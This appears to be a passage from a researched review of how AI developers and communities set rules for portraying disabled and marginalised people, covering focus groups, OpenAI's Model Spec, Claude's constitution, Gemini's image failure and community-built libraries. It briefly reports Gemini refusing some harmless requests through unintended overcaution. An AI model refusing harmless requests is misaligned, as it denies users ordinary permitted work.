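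Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, found that researchers often do not ask such questions at all. In a review of studies of robots for autistic people, most studies had not included autistic people in the design stage, and nearly a fifth had not included their perspectives at any stage. Earlier research had found that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, but only 13.9% of the reviewed studies used such robots.

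### Rules drawn from focus groups

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind turned people's objections into rules for a chatbot. They held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 Americans: 12 women, 9 Latina or Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

Specialists in online abuse listed harmful themes for each group. One chatbot then tried to provoke another into producing examples of these themes, and the researchers picked dialogues that were neither clearly harmless nor extremely offensive. Participants rated six to nine of these dialogues on their own and gave reasons, then discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again.

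In one dialogue, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying. The researchers turned comments like these into 38 rules, including one against assuming things about users that they haven't said. Four specialists checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

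The table compares the subjects of these rules with the subjects of three developers' lists: the early constitution for Anthropic's Claude, the rules for DeepMind's earlier chatbot Sparrow and the rules for Meta's Llama 2. A rule could count towards more than one subject. The table omits consideration, formality and deference, three of the researchers' ten categories.

| Subject | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
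|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Honesty | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

Participants put more emphasis on sources, context and admitting uncertainty than the developers did in their lists. Some of the participants' rules dealt directly with portrayal. Latina and Latino participants ruled out the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, and African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. One participant noticed that chatbots dwell on the problems of some cultures, and said it would seem strange to introduce the United States by mentioning gun violence.

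The method probably accounts for part of the contrast. The researchers chose dialogues with subtle bias for participants to discuss, so impartiality was bound to come up. They also removed the most toxic material, which gave participants less reason to demand rules against it. None of the dialogues was about weapons, which the Llama 2 rules cover. The categories also overlap, which makes the comparison less clear. The researchers counted a rule against prejudice towards a group as impartiality, but their definition of avoiding harm included avoiding harmful stereotypes.

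The differences between the four communities are even less certain. Rules about being considerate made up 19% of the women's list and none of the Latina and Latino list, but each community had only about ten participants, and the communities discussed different dialogues.

Bergman and colleagues did not ask participants to agree on anything or to draft the rules themselves, and they did not train a model. They say it remains to be seen whether community rules reduce harm more effectively than developers' rules.

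### Closed questions, interviews and deliberation

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model should advise an autistic user to skip an office party. A survey might find that 55% of autistic people would want that advice and 45% wouldn't. Interviews might show that the first group fears burnout, while the second is tired of others deciding what they can cope with. If the two groups talked to each other, they might agree that the model should first ask whether the user wants to go, an option the survey didn't include.

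The figures in the example are invented, but the real studies have similar strengths and gaps. Richter and colleagues could estimate how common each preference was and check whether women differed from men. But they couldn't tell whether someone who wanted four women among ten chief executives was trying to be fair or had forgotten an earlier answer. Wohn and colleagues could explain from their interviews why two people reacted differently to the same advice, but they interviewed only 11 people, too few to show which reaction is more common.

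Deliberation lets people respond to one another's reasons, which may change their minds. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the examples and writes up the result. For example, researchers left disputed features out of the guide-cane rubric.

How researchers present an answer can matter as much as the method. Wohn and colleagues showed participants bar charts of how autism changed a model's choices, and many assumed the model was biased or condescending. Some judged it more kindly after reading its explanation. Participants tended to prefer full written advice to the charts. One thought the written advice was more helpful than harmful but saw biases in the charts.

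It isn't clear which reaction a developer should trust. A chart shows a pattern that no single user can see, but it leaves out considerations that an explanation includes. However, a model can give a sympathetic reason for advice it would not have given anyone else, and the explanation may not describe what caused the choice. The comparison is also rough, because participants always saw the charts first and the written advice answered partly different questions. Researchers could randomise the order and use the same dilemmas for both.

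### Who gets asked

Who researchers recruit can limit the answers they get. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers about their experience. Twenty-two projects recruited through organisations, 17 through channels such as social media and advertisements, and ten through personal networks (some used more than one route). Twenty-four projects included the AI system's users, but only 14 included people who would be subject to its decisions. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in five.

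All five interviewees relied on personal networks to recruit participants. Cold calls often failed, but one researcher warned that without them "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Another left out a relevant group because getting institutional approval could have added years to the project, and regretted it. Kim and colleagues' own sample has a similar limitation, since they contacted ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed the five who agreed.

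Such choices affect the studies of portrayal too:

- Wohn and colleagues recruited through autism mailing lists and Reddit, and all 11 participants had a formal diagnosis. Long video interviews would also have been difficult for many autistic people who don't speak. They might want quite different things from a model that gives social advice.
- Bergman and colleagues required fluent English, which excluded many immigrants from discussions about how a chatbot should describe immigrants.
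- Barve and colleagues advertised on Reddit and chose their 17 participants from 239 responses to get a diverse group, but everyone they could choose from used Reddit.
- Richter and colleagues matched their sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. That doesn't guarantee a useful number of people from any small group, such as blind people or women firefighters.

A larger sample recruited through the same channels would not fix these problems, and readers often can't judge how serious the problems are. Twenty of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues examined did not document how they recruited every group involved. Researchers also tended to leave out failed approaches and refusals, even though people may refuse because they distrust the university or company asking. Without those records, readers can't tell whether a group refused to take part or was never contacted.

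## Expert-written rules and community schemes in practice

Developers need a default for portraying people long before researchers agree on whom to ask, and in most cases their own staff write it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the documents that describe how their models should behave, so outsiders can see how much these specify about portrayal.

### What developers' documents say about portrayal

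OpenAI published the eighth version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says its models need to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version therefore groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

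Of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, care is the most relevant to portrayal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the old and new versions, adds that the people affected include both the user and those who appear in the work.

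A blind character in a story appears in the work, so this value presumably covers him, but it doesn't settle whether he should carry a cane. The instruction to follow norms could help if a publisher has a good style guide on disability. But local custom can also be the problem. The Kenyan blind trust, for example, chose many of its pictures because they contradicted what people around it believed about blindness.

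The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had more specific rules. It prohibited hateful content about protected groups, including disabled people, and defined it as slurs, insults and language that "demeans or dehumanizes". It also required the model to uphold fairness. Both rules were at "Root", the top level of the document's hierarchy, so no user or outside developer could switch them off. The fairness rule was mainly about decisions. In its example, the model must give the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

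These rules deal with the worst cases but would probably miss most of the faults that researchers have counted. A picture of an elderly blind man in sunglasses isn't insulting in itself, but it becomes a problem when most pictures of blind people look like that. A rule applied to one answer at a time can't detect a pattern across thousands of answers.

The examples leave gaps too. In one, a professor who calls himself short and balding asks for a roast, and the approved answer jokes about his height. OpenAI labels this as roasting someone for "non-protected characteristics". A professor with dwarfism could send nearly the same message, but his height would be part of a disability. The example doesn't show how the model should tell the two men apart, or whether asking for the joke makes it acceptable. Organisations of people with dwarfism would probably have views on both questions.

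The 2026 revision may not have fixed this weakness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. OpenAI also removed most of its style rules and leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. That makes sense for an answer's length or use of bullet points, but less sense for portrayal, because the user is often not the person portrayed. In Mack and colleagues' experiment with on-screen help, some users kept stereotypes they had noticed because they wanted the person to "look" disabled.

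Anthropic takes another approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the equal treatment of individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups against other values, such as creative freedom. It also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This instruction is more relevant than a ban on slurs to disabled people's complaint that generators only show them in wheelchairs. It is also harder to test, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a story flattens anyone.

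What users get can differ from what either document describes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Researchers have started to measure such gaps. *SpecEval* (2025) uses judge models to check whether developers' models follow the developers' own published guidelines. A judge model can apply a ban on slurs fairly easily, but before it can assess "care", someone must decide what would count as a violation.

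### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of making AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to involve the public, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could give their reasons in their own language. They were members of the general public and did not have to belong to a group whose portrayal was in question.

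Participants, who did not read the Spec, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI then instructed a version of GPT-5 to rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

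This figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, which is a looser test than agreement with the Spec itself. The model had already learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI says this probably influenced its interpretation. It may have ranked some answers according to those preferences even where the Spec gave no guidance. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement fell only to 78%, the Spec would account for little of the agreement.

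Agreement was high on honesty, objectivity and fairness. The differences were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement on fairness is weak evidence of agreement about portrayal, because people can agree that Mike and Maria deserve the same mark and still disagree about how a story should describe either of them.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted new wording, and separately, a model identified disagreements, suggested revisions and kept those that brought the rankings closer to participants'. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

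The company adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. Passages in the October 2025 Spec match two of the findings. The Spec requires the model to respond supportively when a user only hints at suicide, and it approves a paragraph that calls "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people outdated and harmful. The paragraph also states that the criticism is of the practice, not any religion or group. That distinction is useful for portrayal, although it covers only a small part of the subject.

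OpenAI did not make two larger changes, which would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. Participants had considered each prompt separately, so they had little reason to think about someone using the same permission to manipulate millions of voters. That is a fair reason for a company to overrule a survey. But this kind of participation is limited, since OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions.

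OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in its hierarchy, and by October 2025 the rules that matter most for portrayal, those on hateful content and fairness, were both at the top. It did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Constantin reports that, with the 2026 version, OpenAI is again asking the public where they disagree. An open invitation takes little effort, but it mainly reaches people who already follow the company's announcements.

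### Gemini's pictures of the past

The best-known failure of an expert-written rule about portrayal involved Google's Gemini chatbot. In early February 2024, Google let users generate pictures of people with Gemini. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from 1943, and of American founding fathers and popes who did not resemble the real ones. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

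Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post the next day. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that users who asked for a white vet, a Black teacher or people from a particular period should get what they asked for.

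Google didn't publish the tuning. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested to the *Washington Post* that Google might be adding words about ethnic diversity to users' requests before the image generator received them. If so, the generator was following its instructions, because "a German soldier in 1943" would have reached it as a request for a German soldier of some other ethnicity.

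The pictures were historically inaccurate, and dressing Black and Asian people in the uniform of a regime that had persecuted Black Germans and many others was a strange way to include them.

The missing exception for historical requests is hard to write well. A rule that turned variety off for all of them would produce new errors, since Britain's forces in 1943 included large numbers of Indian and African soldiers. The model would need information about who was present at a given time and place. Google took about six months to bring back pictures of people, starting with paying customers in late August, and used a newer image generator.

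The case shows that professionals can write a rule that is reasonable for ordinary requests and release it without checking a fairly predictable exception. The mistake affected all users because they were all subject to the rule. But it was easy to identify who was responsible. Google withdrew the feature within days, and an executive signed an explanation. It is less clear who would have explained a similar mistake in a rule that 1,000 anonymous voters had approved.

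Affected groups might not have written a better rule. A group that wanted more visibility might have written "show us in every kind of role", which could produce the same soldiers. The case also isn't evidence that Gemini would have been fairer without the tuning, given how other generators portray people when nobody intervenes. Nobody outside Google knows how common the false pictures were, because users shared the most striking ones. Developers should test every rule on a list of awkward requests before release. A history teacher or a teenager who plays war games could easily have suggested the request that produced these soldiers.

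### Community Models and the chatbots few people used

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped run the public vote behind the 2024 training comparison, later tried letting communities run the whole process. In CIP's *Community Models*, members of a group use a website to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The software selects principles for the chatbot's constitution by group-aware consensus, as in the earlier vote, but it doesn't retrain the model. For each question, the model consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees it.

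CIP describes three of the groups that tried it:

- Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a chatbot that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English, knew how local government operates and explained technical ideas with local examples.
- Nigerian digital influencers wanted warnings about privacy, misinformation and cultural offence. They also wanted the chatbot to suggest local solutions before outside ones.
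- The Second Life Project, a group for people leaving prison after long sentences, wanted a place to ask questions that might be risky to ask elsewhere.

The last group's constitution told the model always to recommend legal counsel over contacting a parole officer. Standard advice can be dangerous for these users because a therapist who works for a parole department may pass on what they say. CIP says outside expert panels were unlikely to find needs like this one, but it didn't ask such a panel, and a defence lawyer might well have given the same advice. Still, a developer looking for experts on emotional support would probably have consulted a psychologist, who might not have known about the problem.

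All three groups finished their constitutions and had working chatbots. They were enthusiastic about writing the constitutions but then made little use of the chatbots. CIP gives no usage figures, so it isn't clear whether a few people kept using them or nearly everyone stopped.

CIP offers several explanations. People mostly use chatbots alone, for their own tasks, and can get much of what they want from an ordinary one by changing the prompt. The groups also tended to agree on broad values such as respect before they identified anything that existing chatbots got wrong. And the new chatbots had no obvious place in people's routines. CIP now recommends starting with specific requests that existing models handle badly, and showing people the existing and new models' answers side by side. It did not publish such a comparison for these groups, so there is no measure of how much their constitutions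 improved the answers.

CIP concludes that community rules are most useful in systems that people can't adjust for themselves, such as a school district's tutoring program or a court's software. Portrayal fits this description better than a personal chatbot does, because the people portrayed may not be the ones writing the prompts. A blind woman can't reword an advertiser's request for a picture of a blind person, but she may benefit from better rules even if she never uses the program. Low use of the three chatbots is therefore weak evidence against community guidance on portrayal. The lesson about distribution still applies, however, because even excellent guidance has no effect until someone with a widely used model adopts it.

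### Microsoft's libraries and the Ottobock project

Microsoft can solve that distribution problem more easily than a charity can because it has its own products, but its image libraries are still a research project. Microsoft says it is using the Community Library Creator in a controlled way with selected advocacy organisations while it works on the engineering, safety and legal controls needed to include more. Black Albinism, an organisation for Black people with albinism, has contributed photographs. Microsoft says such a community might point out details like hats worn for sun protection and people sitting close to their work because of poor eyesight.

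Ottobock, a German company that makes prosthetic limbs, joined because it wanted AI systems to learn from pictures like those in its earlier advertising campaigns, which showed people with limb differences dancing and travelling. Image generators sometimes give amputees extra limbs. According to Microsoft, most online pictures of people with limb differences show them in medical or athletic settings, so the models have few examples of them at work or having coffee with friends.

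Ottobock has formed a group of people with upper and lower limb differences to choose and annotate photographs, including scenes of parenting and cooking. They will then judge AI-generated pictures by the same standards. The company plans to publish the finished library on an open-source platform, unlike Little People of America, which keeps its library closed. Martin Böhm, Ottobock's chief experience officer, told Microsoft that the community, not "researchers or brand teams", has editorial authority.

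Ottobock is a manufacturer, whereas the other organisations exist to represent or serve their communities. It has a commercial interest in pictures of people wearing prostheses, and some amputees prefer not to wear one. Nothing suggests that the library will leave them out, but Ottobock could reassure people by reporting how many of its photographs show amputees without a prosthesis, and by asking amputees unconnected with the company whether the balance seems right.

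Microsoft has announced little beyond aims for these newer projects, and it has published no measured results for Ottobock or Black Albinism. The results from the earlier libraries are for automated judges and filters, not for image generators, where most users would notice an improvement.

Microsoft's research team in India works with civil society organisations to write tests of AI text answers about health, law, education and finance. Sunayana Sitaram, one of the team's leaders, gives the example of a maternal-health chatbot whose answers need to account for places where it is illegal for medical staff to reveal a baby's sex before birth. Suggesting a gender-reveal party there would make little sense. Sitaram told Microsoft that the team had shown that community input can work at scale in such tests, but Microsoft's article includes no figures. The tests concern the quality of advice more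 than the portrayal of Indian women.

### Practical trade-offs

Guidance often has more than one kind of author. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, convened a task force of 18 people to advise companies on consulting the public. According to Park's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, all of them worked professionally in AI or digital technology, and most also identified as members of marginalised groups, so some might have been invited either as experts or as members of an affected group. They included researchers from Google, Apple and IBM, as well as Keoni Mahelona of the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media. Park acknowledges that the members were able to spend time on these questions, unlike many of the people whom companies want to consult.

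The table groups guidance by who supplied most of its content. The figures in each row come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the four sources. "Unmeasured" means there seems to be no published result that answers the question.

| | Affected groups | General public | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | A Kenyan lead in Thieme and colleagues' study added blind farmers after visiting rural areas | Unmeasured | Google's tuning of Gemini missed historical settings | GPT-4o wrongly required a screen on braille notetakers in Johnson and colleagues' study |
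| Coverage | Three organisations covered two types of disability for Thieme and colleagues | Huang and colleagues' 75 principles included one on disabled people and none on stereotypes | OpenAI's 2025 rule on hateful content covered all protected groups, in general terms | GPT-4o wrote rubrics for all six of Johnson and colleagues' objects; wider coverage is unmeasured |
| Cost | Roughly 40 working days per lead for Thieme and colleagues; workshops of up to two hours for Johnson and colleagues | Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 people; the cost in money is unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
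| Consistency | One lead's ratings agreed at 0.54 with his own six months later in the Community Scorers study | Unmeasured | Xu and colleagues' specialists agreed at 0.65 on blindness and 0.97 on dwarfism | Disabled readers found GPT-4o's comments on ableist language more consistent than people's in Smith and colleagues' study |
| Testability | Two researchers applying Johnson and colleagues' rubrics agreed on 64 to 100% of pictures, depending on the object | Huang and colleagues trained and tested a model on public principles; the effect on portrayal is unmeasured | *SpecEval* checks models against their developers' documents | Model-written questions, based on experts' guidelines, raised the best dwarfism score from 0.57 to 0.78 for Xu and colleagues |
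| Accountability | Microsoft says organisations own their libraries; their control over trained models is unmeasured | OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants | Google paused Gemini's pictures of people and explained the fault publicly | Unmeasured |
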